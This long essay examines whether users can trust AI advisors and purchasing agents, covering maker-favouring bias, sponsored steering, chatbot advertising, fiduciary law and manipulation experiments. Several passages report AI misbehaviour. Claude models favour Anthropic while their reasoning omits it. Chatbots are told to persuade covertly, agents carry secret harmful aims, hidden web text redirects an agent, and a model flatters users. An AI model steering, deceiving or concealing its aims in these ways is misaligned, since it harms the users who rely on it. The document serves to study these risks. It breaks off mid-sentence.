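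In the most recent study, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), users mentioned that they might invest in a particular AI company, then asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models estimated a lower probability of a burst when the company was Anthropic. Their written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely its effect on the estimate. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

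The choice of company could have legitimately changed the question, since some companies would survive a crash better than others. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the user quoted a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company, then asked whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with such models. The tagged company should have made no difference, but the results were similar to those of the first test.

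GPT models were biased in some tests. When coding agents graded answers that all came from one model, Anthropic's agent scored those labeled as Claude's higher than those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models, and many of the biases were small. Still, the results are a good reason not to ask a model whether its maker deserves trust.

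### Shopping agents

Those biases could all have arisen without anyone at these companies intending them. Commercial incentives are a separate concern because they give a company a reason to introduce a bias or leave one uncorrected.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user had set a limit of $500, so she is probably delighted. (A human agent who did this would be breaking the law.)

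Amazon's shopping agents are an obvious place to look for such behavior. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe "Buy for Me", which Amazon introduced in April 2025 to buy products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which bases its recommendations on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon sells its own products, sells advertising to other sellers and gains from keeping shoppers in the app. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect its recommendations.

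They identify an incentive but don't report any measured case of steering. Amazon also has a lot of future business to lose, which makes crude cheating unlikely. But a shopper who pays $25 too much for a blender usually won't find out, and the calculation above suggests that reputation does little to deter such gains.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads don't influence answers, that a label sets each ad apart from the answer, and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations. Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads, but subscribers to the more expensive plans don't. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

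OpenAI's February announcement said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, but the policy has since changed. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that in April OpenAI added wording under which medical, legal and financial advice is "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default". OpenAI told the outlet that it shows ads in such conversations only in limited circumstances. According to Search Engine Journal, health insurers can now advertise if OpenAI approves them individually, and OpenAI has updated its February announcement three times without changing it to match the new policy. According to an OpenAI help page, ads still don't appear near conversations about personal health.

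It's hard to say whether somebody like Ruth would see an insurer's ad if she asked ChatGPT which plans cover her drug, because her question would be about both insurance and her health. If she looked up the rule, she would most likely find the announcement of the older one first.

The more important promise is that ads don't influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and picks the ad. If it works as described, an insurer can't simply buy a sentence in an answer. But both systems belong to a company that earns more when conversations lead to purchases. A future model that learned to steer conversations toward shopping would increase advertising income even if no ad affected the wording of a reply. There is no evidence OpenAI has trained a model to do this.

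OpenAI does face financial pressure, though. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the company had 20,000 advertisers in late August and wants the advertising income to help cover its AI costs. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counted more than 100,000 advertisers in 89 countries. But OpenAI also sells subscriptions and services to businesses, and it would risk that income too if someone showed that advertisers could pay to influence its answers.

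OpenAI said in March that ads in ChatGPT had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's recommendations, because users who can't detect steering will keep trusting it. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT recommends a company's products before and after the company starts to advertise, using rivals that don't advertise as a control. Outsiders would have plenty of cases to study because so many companies have started advertising.

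Deployers who want sponsored answers can get them by instructing the model to favor a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a user request of about twenty words removed the effect in every one of them, except for harmful sponsored products, where the remedy didn't apply. The request is useful for anyone who consults a chatbot, but less so for Ruth, whose agent buys the plan without first showing her a recommendation. A deployer who knew about the request could also write instructions to counter it.

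### Guidelines, subscriptions, open weights and nonprofits

Developers can offer several grounds for trust, and published guidelines for a model's behavior are the easiest to produce. On their own they are only promises, but a specific promise makes a breach easier to recognize, and so more likely to be discovered and to damage the developer's reputation. Betley and colleagues could call Claude's undisclosed bias a failure partly because Anthropic has published what it expects of Claude. Their finding also shows that a model may not follow its guidelines, even when the developer seems to mean them. Readers of the guidelines also learn little about the instructions that a broker adds.

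Subscriptions remove one conflict of interest. A company funded by its users' fees has no advertisers to please, and it loses money when users leave. But it profits from whatever keeps them paying, which may include flattery. Paying for an ad-free plan also doesn't get Ruth a separately trained model. If advertising ever influenced how OpenAI trained its models, subscribers could get the same slanted answers without the ads.

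Some developers release a model's parameters, or *weights*, for anyone to download. Outsiders can then test the model as much as they like, and a user who runs her own copy knows that nobody will change it without warning. However, open weights don't make a model's aims readable, and releasing them may weaken the developer's incentive to keep users' trust. A developer that gives a model away earns little from its users directly, so it has less to lose if they stop using the model, unless it sells something else under the same name.

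Klein and Leffler assume that managers care only about wealth, which fits nonprofits less well. An organization without shareholders has fewer people who would profit from cheating, and it may attract staff who value honesty, but it still has to pay for chips. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation kept control of the business, and the business began testing ads less than four months later. Ads needn't make ChatGPT disloyal to its users, but nonprofit control didn't rule them out.

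### Judging a model by its maker or its country

Many people will dislike judging a model by who made it, because this can easily turn into prejudice against foreigners or into brand loyalty. An engineer in Hangzhou may care as much about Ruth's interests as one in San Francisco, and a company's admirers will excuse conduct they condemn in a rival.

The evidence partly supports this complaint. Buyl and colleagues found clear differences among American models, and between Chinese models made for the domestic market and those made for international use. Region is therefore only a rough guide to any single model. Gemini's slight bias against Google shows that we can't assume a model will favor its own maker.

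A developer's identity is relevant when it reveals a specific stake in the question. It is reasonable to discount a Chinese model's answers about Hong Kong activists, because its developer is subject to a government that has a stake in the subject and because researchers have measured the difference in the answers, but that is no reason to expect the model to misread a drug list. Similarly, Amazon's agent deserves more suspicion about where to buy a blender than about how to clean one. Ruth might learn something useful from the laws that bind the company and from who pays it, but not from the nationality of its engineers.

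A developer's stake in an answer is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it wrong. A fair-minded user would check just as carefully when she admires the developer. The more direct evidence she has about the model, the less weight she should give to who developed it. If a tester had swapped the commissions in a thousand pairs of plans and the agent's choices had stayed the same, Ruth could largely stop worrying about who pays the broker, at least until the next update.

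Without such a test, she can still use what she knows about incentives to choose a second opinion. Another broker's agent would be a poor choice, since the same insurers probably pay that broker the same commissions. A chatbot whose deployer takes no money from insurers would be much better. If it ran on the same model as her agent, it would share many of the agent's mistakes about drug lists, but it wouldn't have the broker's instructions.

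## Legal duties of loyalty to the user

Reputation does little to deter steering that customers can't detect. Few clients of lawyers or trustees could tell slightly self-serving advice from good advice either. Clients defer anyway, partly because the law makes these advisors *fiduciaries*, people or firms bound to put another's interests first within a defined role.

*Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on what fiduciary relationships have in common. The fiduciary offers a service that takes some expertise, and the client has to hand over property or power to get it. This puts the client at risk, and watching the fiduciary closely would cost too much. Ruth's agent fits this description well. It knows the insurance market, it has her card number, and she can't check its choice against ninety-nine other plans.

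Fiduciaries owe two main duties. The *duty of care* requires reasonable diligence and prudence, and the *duty of loyalty* requires them to act for the client's benefit rather than their own. If Ruth's agent were a human fiduciary, carelessly misreading a drug list would breach the duty of care, and picking a plan because it pays a commission would breach the duty of loyalty. The duty of loyalty also requires disclosing relevant facts and avoiding conflicts between clients, which is why Dina and Paul would normally need separate lawyers.

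An agent can breach the duty of loyalty even when the client gets exactly what she asked for. Riedl and Desai describe a client who wants 100 widgets and is willing to pay $10,000. Her agent buys them for $9,000, charges her $10,000 and keeps the difference. US agency law forbids this, because everything the agent does in that role must be for the client's benefit.

### Taking back the profit

Courts can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over the profit it made, which the law treats as the client's from the start. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2025, three professionals had pursued for themselves a business opportunity they were supposed to secure for their companies. Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) reports that they had to give up $134 million in profits. Middleton and Graves (2025) explain in *No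 Causation Defence for Self-Interested Fiduciaries* that the judges unanimously refused to let fiduciaries keep profits they could have earned without a breach.

This changes the incentive to cheat. Suppose that steering Ruth to a certain plan costs her $300 and earns the broker $500. If a court only made the broker compensate her, it would be $200 better off even if she caught it every time. If the court takes the whole $500, the broker gains nothing.

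A broker that must give up its secret profits if caught, but expects to be caught only one time in ten, still keeps 90% of them on average. Taking back profits therefore can't make cheating unprofitable on average unless the firm has something else to lose. The firm in Klein and Leffler's model has future business worth 90. With a 10% chance of being caught, the fear of losing that business deters it from cheating for gains of up to 9, and taking back its profits as well raises that limit only to 10. With a 50% chance, taking back profits raises the limit from 45 to 90.

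The rule also applies only if there is a fiduciary duty to breach. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Respondents) v Close Brothers Limited (Appellant)* (2025) concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, which they disclosed to the customers only partly or not at all. Bristows' *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd* explains that the court refused to treat these payments as bribes because that would require a fiduciary duty of loyalty. According to Whayman (2026), in *The Motor Finance Litigation Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd [2025] UKSC 33*, a consumer credit statute now regulates secret commissions in such sales. People who buy insurance through an AI agent could easily be in the same position as the car buyers, but without a statute written for their case.

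### What AI companies promise now

In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four companies expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care, or expressly denied being the user's agent. But all of them used warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability to make the user bear the risk of relying on the product. Paying for a subscription didn't change this.

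In their terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on Claude's outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy", and Google told users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Anthropic and xAI capped their liability to a user at $100 or a sum based on what the user had paid, whichever was greater. Google's cap was at least $200. The companies may have changed these terms since April.

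A user who followed Anthropic's term would consult Claude but never defer to it in the strict sense. The term is reasonable advice for using a chatbot, but it is hard to follow with an agent that completes a purchase before the user has seen anything to confirm.

Ruth's contract is with the broker, which could promise her more than the developer does. Boine notes that states differ on which relationships they treat as fiduciary, so the broker may already owe her some duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges will extend such duties to AI developers and deployers without new legislation. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly.

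Other laws help only a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, not conflicts of interest. Where the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies, it may let a user undo a mistaken purchase if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake. That would help if the agent bought the wrong plan by accident, but probably not if the purchase went as the broker intended.

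### Promising specific duties by contract

Companies could also promise loyalty voluntarily. Greenwood proposes *observable contractual loyalty*, in which the company behind an agent promises specific behavior that others can check, without accepting all of agency law. For example, it might promise to disclose any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. If the company breaks a promise, the user can sue for breach of contract without showing that the company was a fiduciary. Testers can check the same promises, as Greenwood's own tests did.

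Some software companies already accept duties like these. In the US, what a client tells a lawyer is normally privileged, so a court can't force either of them to reveal it. A 1961 appeals court decision, *United States v. Kovel*, extended this protection to outsiders who work as the lawyer's agents and whose help the lawyer needs to advise the client. Companies that sell software to law firms therefore often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, with strict limits on what they do with its data. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms are a commercial choice, not a necessity. This seems right, but law firms have an advantage over Ruth because every seller knows they can't safely buy a product without such an agreement.

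Like a developer's published guidelines, a specific promise from the broker is some evidence of loyalty if someone is likely to notice a breach. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* argues that claiming loyalty in the terms of service isn't enough, and suggests testing the claim with independent audits and simulated purchases. The broker also chooses the wording, so if it promises only to disclose its commissions, it can do so and still favor the plans that pay it the most.

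### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that Congress should impose the duty. They think disclosing conflicts of interest is useful but insufficient, because it helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate the disclosure, and an alternative if they dislike what they read. An agent might even accept, on its user's behalf, the terms that contain the disclosure.

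Another weakness of disclosure is that a broker could truthfully say "we may receive commissions from insurers" whether or not commissions influenced its advice. Ruth would learn from this notice that the broker had a motive to steer her, but not whether it did.

The proposal would give developers and deployers four obligations:

- They must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
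- They must not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They may use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The duty would fall on the companies, because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment. It would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within that task. It presumably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only recommended a plan. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties are already familiar.

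### The AI AGENT Act

The June 2026 discussion draft of U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* contains some similar duties. It would let people choose an AI agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million U.S. customers. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary prudence and keep records that she could see. It could not use her data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties.

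Companies that offer such agents would register with the FTC, which could let them certify themselves at first. A certificate from an approved independent body would create a presumption that a company complies. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their income from a single agent company or platform. A certifier paid equally by ten agent companies would still qualify, though it would have some reason to please them.

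The FTC would enforce the draft law and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. This approach suits cases involving AI agents, because a biased agent may cause small losses to thousands of people. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes all this as a duty of loyalty, but the wording has gaps. The ban on self-dealing covers acts that benefit the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, whereas a commission would go to the company. The clause about reasonable expectations would probably cover such a commission, but the draft would be clearer if it covered this explicitly. The draft might not protect Ruth anyway, because a health insurance marketplace could well have fewer than 50 million customers.

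U.S. Senate records show that Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

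### Can a company serve users and shareholders?

The best-known criticism of such duties predates AI agents. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed treating companies that hold a great deal of personal data, such as Facebook, as "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of these companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also argued that a company that makes its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users in any serious sense, and that a vague duty might distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model itself.

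Genasci Smith and colleagues give a good answer to the point about shareholders: companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, and these sometimes override duties to shareholders. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a clear legal duty to users would limit what shareholders could demand.

The point about business models is harder to answer. A broker that depends on commissions that vary by insurer has a conflict of interest in every sale. A strict duty would forbid that business, while a lenient one would allow it if the broker disclosed the conflict, even though the duty was supposed to improve on disclosure. One solution is to require every insurer to pay the broker the same flat fee, which would remove the broker's reason to prefer one insurer to another. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act to push companies toward subscriptions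 and flat fees.

Khan and Pozen's criticism also applies less to Ruth's agent than to a social network. She gave the agent one task with a fairly clear aim, much as a client does with a lawyer, so we can use that aim to judge whether the agent was disloyal.

### Proving a breach, and deciding whose it was

A court would struggle to tell whether a recommendation was biased. If the agent picked a plan that cost Ruth $300 more than another, the broker could reply that the plan had better hospitals, and nobody could point to a line of code that made the agent favor the commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, since users can't see these breaches and usually lose little from each one. They want companies to report incidents to the FTC. But a broker is unlikely to report steering that it hasn't noticed or would like to hide, so a regulator would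 also need to compare thousands of recommendations itself.

Traditional fiduciary law partly avoids the problem by forbidding secret profits, whether or not the advice was bad. An investigator can find a commission in a broker's accounts much more easily than a preference hidden among billions of parameters. The self-dealing clause in Warner's draft lacks this advantage because someone would have to prove that the user suffered a detriment.

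Accidental bias is harder to deal with. According to Boine, a duty of loyalty is about the fiduciary's state of mind, while a duty of care is about injury. A developer that unknowingly trained a model to favor one insurer may not have been disloyal. Ruth might have to argue that the developer was careless, by showing that reasonable testing would have revealed the bias.

It is also unclear who the fiduciary should be. The developer may have caused the bias, but the broker chose the instructions and took the commission. The Stanford proposal covers both, so neither can simply blame the other. Warner's draft covers whoever "operates or offers" the agent, which would include the broker but probably not a developer that only sold the broker the model. The definition also includes people who run an agent for themselves, so if Ruth downloaded an open-source agent, she would be the provider responsible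 for its loyalty to her.

### What the duty would cost

Companies would have to keep records, test their agents and insure themselves against claims, and they would pass much of the cost on to customers. Greenwood grants that companies have good reason to worry about accepting every duty in agency law. Fear of liability could also lead them to make their agents overly cautious. If Ruth's agent asked her to approve every click, she would get little out of delegating.

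Limiting the duty to certain tasks and requiring consent only for serious actions would reduce these costs. Whether the remaining cost is worthwhile depends on how much steering the duty prevents. If it added $20 a year to Ruth's bill and cut her chance of losing $300 from 20% to 10%, she would come out $10 ahead. If it cut the chance only to 15%, she would lose $5. (All of these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

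### When a legal duty is evidence of loyalty

A voluntary promise can help Ruth tell loyal brokers from disloyal ones. A law that binds every broker can't do that, so it should raise her confidence in her broker only if it makes some disloyal brokers act loyally. Suppose she is 80% confident that her broker would serve her loyally without the law. Her confidence should rise to 90% if the law makes half of the disloyal brokers act loyally, and to 82% if it changes the behavior of only a tenth of them.

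The size of this effect depends on enforcement. Suppose steering a customer earns the broker an extra $50, and a broker that gets caught must return the $50 and pay a fine. With a fine of $100 per customer, steering remains profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above one third. With a fine of $5,000, a chance of about 1% is enough to deter it. But fines work only on people. They can make a broker change its agent's instructions or test the agent more carefully, but they can't remove a bias that nobody knows how to find.

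The law can also make delegating safer without making loyalty more likely. If a hostile agent could cause Ruth a loss of 10, she needs to be 94% confident in its loyalty before she delegates. If she could reliably recover four fifths of that loss, the threshold would fall to about 79%, and her original 80% would be just enough. A contract that capped her claim at $100 would barely lower the threshold. Under Warner's draft, whether she recovered anything would depend on the FTC.

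Before relying on such a law, Ruth should find out how regulators enforce it. If they have never penalized anyone, it could be because no broker steers its customers or because nobody has checked. She would have much more reason for confidence if regulators tested thousands of recommendations a year and published the results, including the names of the brokers they fined.

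## How deference is abused and whether users notice

A regulator that caught Ruth's agent steering customers would still have to find out who or what caused it. The broker or the developer could have built in a preference for plans that earn them more money. An insurer could have paid for that preference, or planted text on its web pages that tricked the agent. Or the agent could have developed an aim in training that nobody intended. In each case, the abuse works because customers have stopped checking the agent's advice, often because it used to be good.

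### Experiments on concealed steering

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, examined what a bank could achieve with a chatbot that gives slanted advice. Their 3,700 participants included investors, who saved a fixed amount in an index fund over six periods and chose between two providers. There was always a right choice, whatever the market did, but it was hard to see. The first provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. Out of 100 units, the first provider's fees leave (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 before any investment returns, and the second's leave (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18, so the second is better. For somebody who saves only 45 units at a time, the first is better, by 39.13 to 37.83.

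Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others first talked to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini, that the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen provider. Of these investors, 87.2% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the better provider, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. The model could have helped everyone, because it found the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to.

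These figures imply that an investor who can't tell whether the chatbot is promoting the better provider should consult it only if it does so more than about 55% of the time. Human advisors who earned a commission swayed investors less than the chatbot did, whichever provider they promoted. With these advisors, 80.1% of investors chose correctly when they were steered toward the better provider, and 48.8% did when they were steered toward the worse one.

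Whoever controls an advisor's instructions can also use it to spread opinions, as happened with Grok's remarks about "white genocide".

Outsiders can pay for influence instead. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog. The researchers marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored and promoted them in different ways:

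| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

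The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among those a reader identified as promoted, and readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. Hiding the intent reduced the sponsors' sales somewhat, but their share was still nearly double what it was with search results, and few readers noticed the promotion.

The readers may not have lost much. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average. Readers could also swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When they learned about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep their book. The fund experiment is better evidence of harm because one provider was worse for everyone who chose it.

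An outsider can also influence an advisor without paying anybody. A web page can contain text in the same color as its background, which people can't see but a model reading the page can. If the text is an instruction to recommend a certain policy, the model may treat it as coming from its user. The broker's honesty wouldn't protect Ruth, because the broker might not know about the hidden text.

AI systems sometimes deceive people without anyone paying or instructing them to, as METR's list of 25 incidents shows. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well users resist a system with a hidden aim. The study gave 233 people hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral AI agent, and others to an agent with secret instructions to promote a harmful option.

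In financial problems, the manipulative agents moved people to a harmful option in about 60% of cases, compared with 28% or 36% for the neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). In emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative agents and 13% for the neutral one. Giving a manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics didn't raise these rates. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the manipulative agents helpful.

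The researchers chose the agents' aims, so the experiment measures how vulnerable people are, not how often AI systems develop such aims. It may also understate the danger from a system that could wait for higher stakes before misleading anyone.

### Why a small bias is worth so much

Suppose a broker's AI agent serves 2 million customers a year, and for 5% of them two plans are so close that nobody could call either choice a mistake. If the broker earns an extra $50 each time the agent steers one of these customers to the more profitable plan, one hidden instruction earns the broker $5 million a year. A human broker with 200 clients would have to steer ten of them dishonestly to earn $500.

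An insurer could also afford to pay roughly that $5 million for the instruction, and a criminal could hope to gain about as much by changing it. A widely used advisor is therefore a much more attractive target than any human broker.

A single model's mistakes all go in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of thousands of human advisors partly cancel out. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment on pension choices in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios and GPT-4o recommended more conservative ones. A pension company that switched from one model to the other could change how much risk all its customers took, and a customer who saw only her own recommendation couldn't detect the change.

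### What warnings achieve

The obvious remedy is to tell people what they are dealing with. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this remedy on 1,500 adults in the UK. Each rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it.

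Support rose by 12.6 points without any label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that an AI system had generated the content. The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular position and hide its purpose.

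Greubel and colleagues had less success with disclosure. In one version of their experiment, they presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. This made no detectable difference. But they didn't say which choice would earn the bonus, so investors couldn't tell in which direction to correct the advice.

The "Sponsored" labels did identify the promoted books, but they barely helped either. Perhaps readers didn't mind, since a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other. A disclosure probably works best when it tells people what the advisor is trying to make them do and why they should resist. In the political experiment, half of the effect remained even with that kind of disclosure. And an outsider who has tricked an advisor won't disclose anything.

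Warnings also do little unless people act on them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment with 477 people at Penn State in which a chatbot gave false health information, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon didn't reduce their trust, but people who clicked a button to check the information became more skeptical. Nearly half of those who had the button used it. Ordinary users may check much less. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that under 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

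### People ask for verdicts more often than they think

Users could also be careful by asking AI systems for facts and options and making the decisions themselves. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how far users do this. It distinguishes requests that treat a model as an oracle, such as "Should I quit my job?", from requests for help making up one's own mind, such as "What should I consider before quitting?"

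In one study, a language model classified 140,834 messages that 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages about personal and subjective questions, the odds that a given user was asking for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began by asking for a verdict half the time would be doing so 58% of the time a year later. Requests for a decision and for an interpretation of somebody's behavior both became more common, while requests for a set of options declined.

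Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the kind of request they made most often to AI systems. Participants ranked asking for a decision third, but it was the most common. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" After seeing the analysis, 19 said they wanted to ask for fewer decisions, although 25 thought their overall use was about right.

The sample is small, and the researchers selected people who already used AI for personal questions. Requests for verdicts did not rise overall in an older public collection of ChatGPT conversations. People may also ask for a verdict and not follow it. But people who don't know how often they ask are unlikely to be deciding case by case whether deferring to the AI is justified.

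A model's behavior can also encourage people to ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analyzed a three-week trial with 1,015 people. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5% to one that contradicted users, and 4.4% to a balanced one. If people were adjusting their deference to the quality of the advisor, they should have asked the two slanted chatbots for fewer verdicts than the balanced one.

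### Trust and influence come apart

People also value AI advice more than its record justifies. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found in two stock-forecasting experiments that participants would pay the most for an algorithm's advice, although it was no better than advice from experts or peers. They relied on it about as heavily as on the experts' advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025), as reported by Greubel and colleagues, found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

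Human involvement can make AI advice more attractive for equally poor reasons. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that customers benefited largely because the human's presence served as a surface cue that made the advice more appealing. A broker could therefore make an AI agent more persuasive by adding a friendly employee to the conversation, even if the employee checked none of the advice.

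Surveys suggest that knowing about the risks doesn't stop people from deferring. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, the UK's financial regulator found that 38% of 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are considering it would happily make an investment decision based only on an AI system's output. In the same group, 86% understood that they should check the sources it refers to, so at least 24% gave both answers. The regulator also found that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

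pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* reported in November 2026 that an aversion to AI doesn't reduce its influence on people's decisions. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, drew this conclusion from investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe what appear to be the first two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked people whether they preferred an AI or a human advisor, gave them advice from one or the other over 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game, and measured how far they took the advice into account.

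This means a skeptic can still benefit from good advice, but Ruth's general suspicion of AI may not protect her from a bad agent.

An experiment from the same month seems to point the other way. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. There were 572 participants, including those who acted as advisors. People rated the AI advisor as far more trustworthy, convincing and rational than the human one, but their donations didn't differ detectably:

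| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| None | £30.40 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |

People in London were influenced despite their distrust, whereas here trust didn't lead to influence. These findings are compatible if people's opinion of an advisor has little to do with how much it influences them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that similarly separates evaluating advice as a bystander from deciding whether to follow it. Someone can dislike AI in general and still find a particular forecast useful, or admire an advisor whose advice doesn't change her mind.

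Maier and colleagues offer another explanation, that the two kinds of advisor recommended nearly the same thing. Among advisors who named a figure, the AI ones suggested £36.70 on average and the human ones £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, though, it adapted to what users wanted and affirmed their plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. An advisor that agrees with a user has little opportunity to change the user's decision. In the experiments on concealed steering, by contrast, the chatbot had a fixed target and kept pushing users toward it.

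How easily people are steered probably also depends on the kind of question. Most people know roughly how generous they want to be, and the donors' first answers strongly predicted their final ones, but few people know which combination of fees is cheaper. Sabour and colleagues also found that people kept a good first choice more often in emotional problems than in financial ones (29.9% against 12.6%). Ruth's choice of insurance is more like the fund problem, so she would be easier to steer than the donors were.

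The donation experiment also can't rule out an effect that would matter at scale. Donations were £4.60 lower with AI advice than with none, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. If millions of people asked the same model, even a fall of £1 per person would cost charities millions of pounds.

### Expecting an AI system to choose as we would

People may also defer too much because they misjudge what an AI system would choose for them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Each person also tended to expect the model to choose much as they had, and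 experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce this tendency.

He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with a formula:

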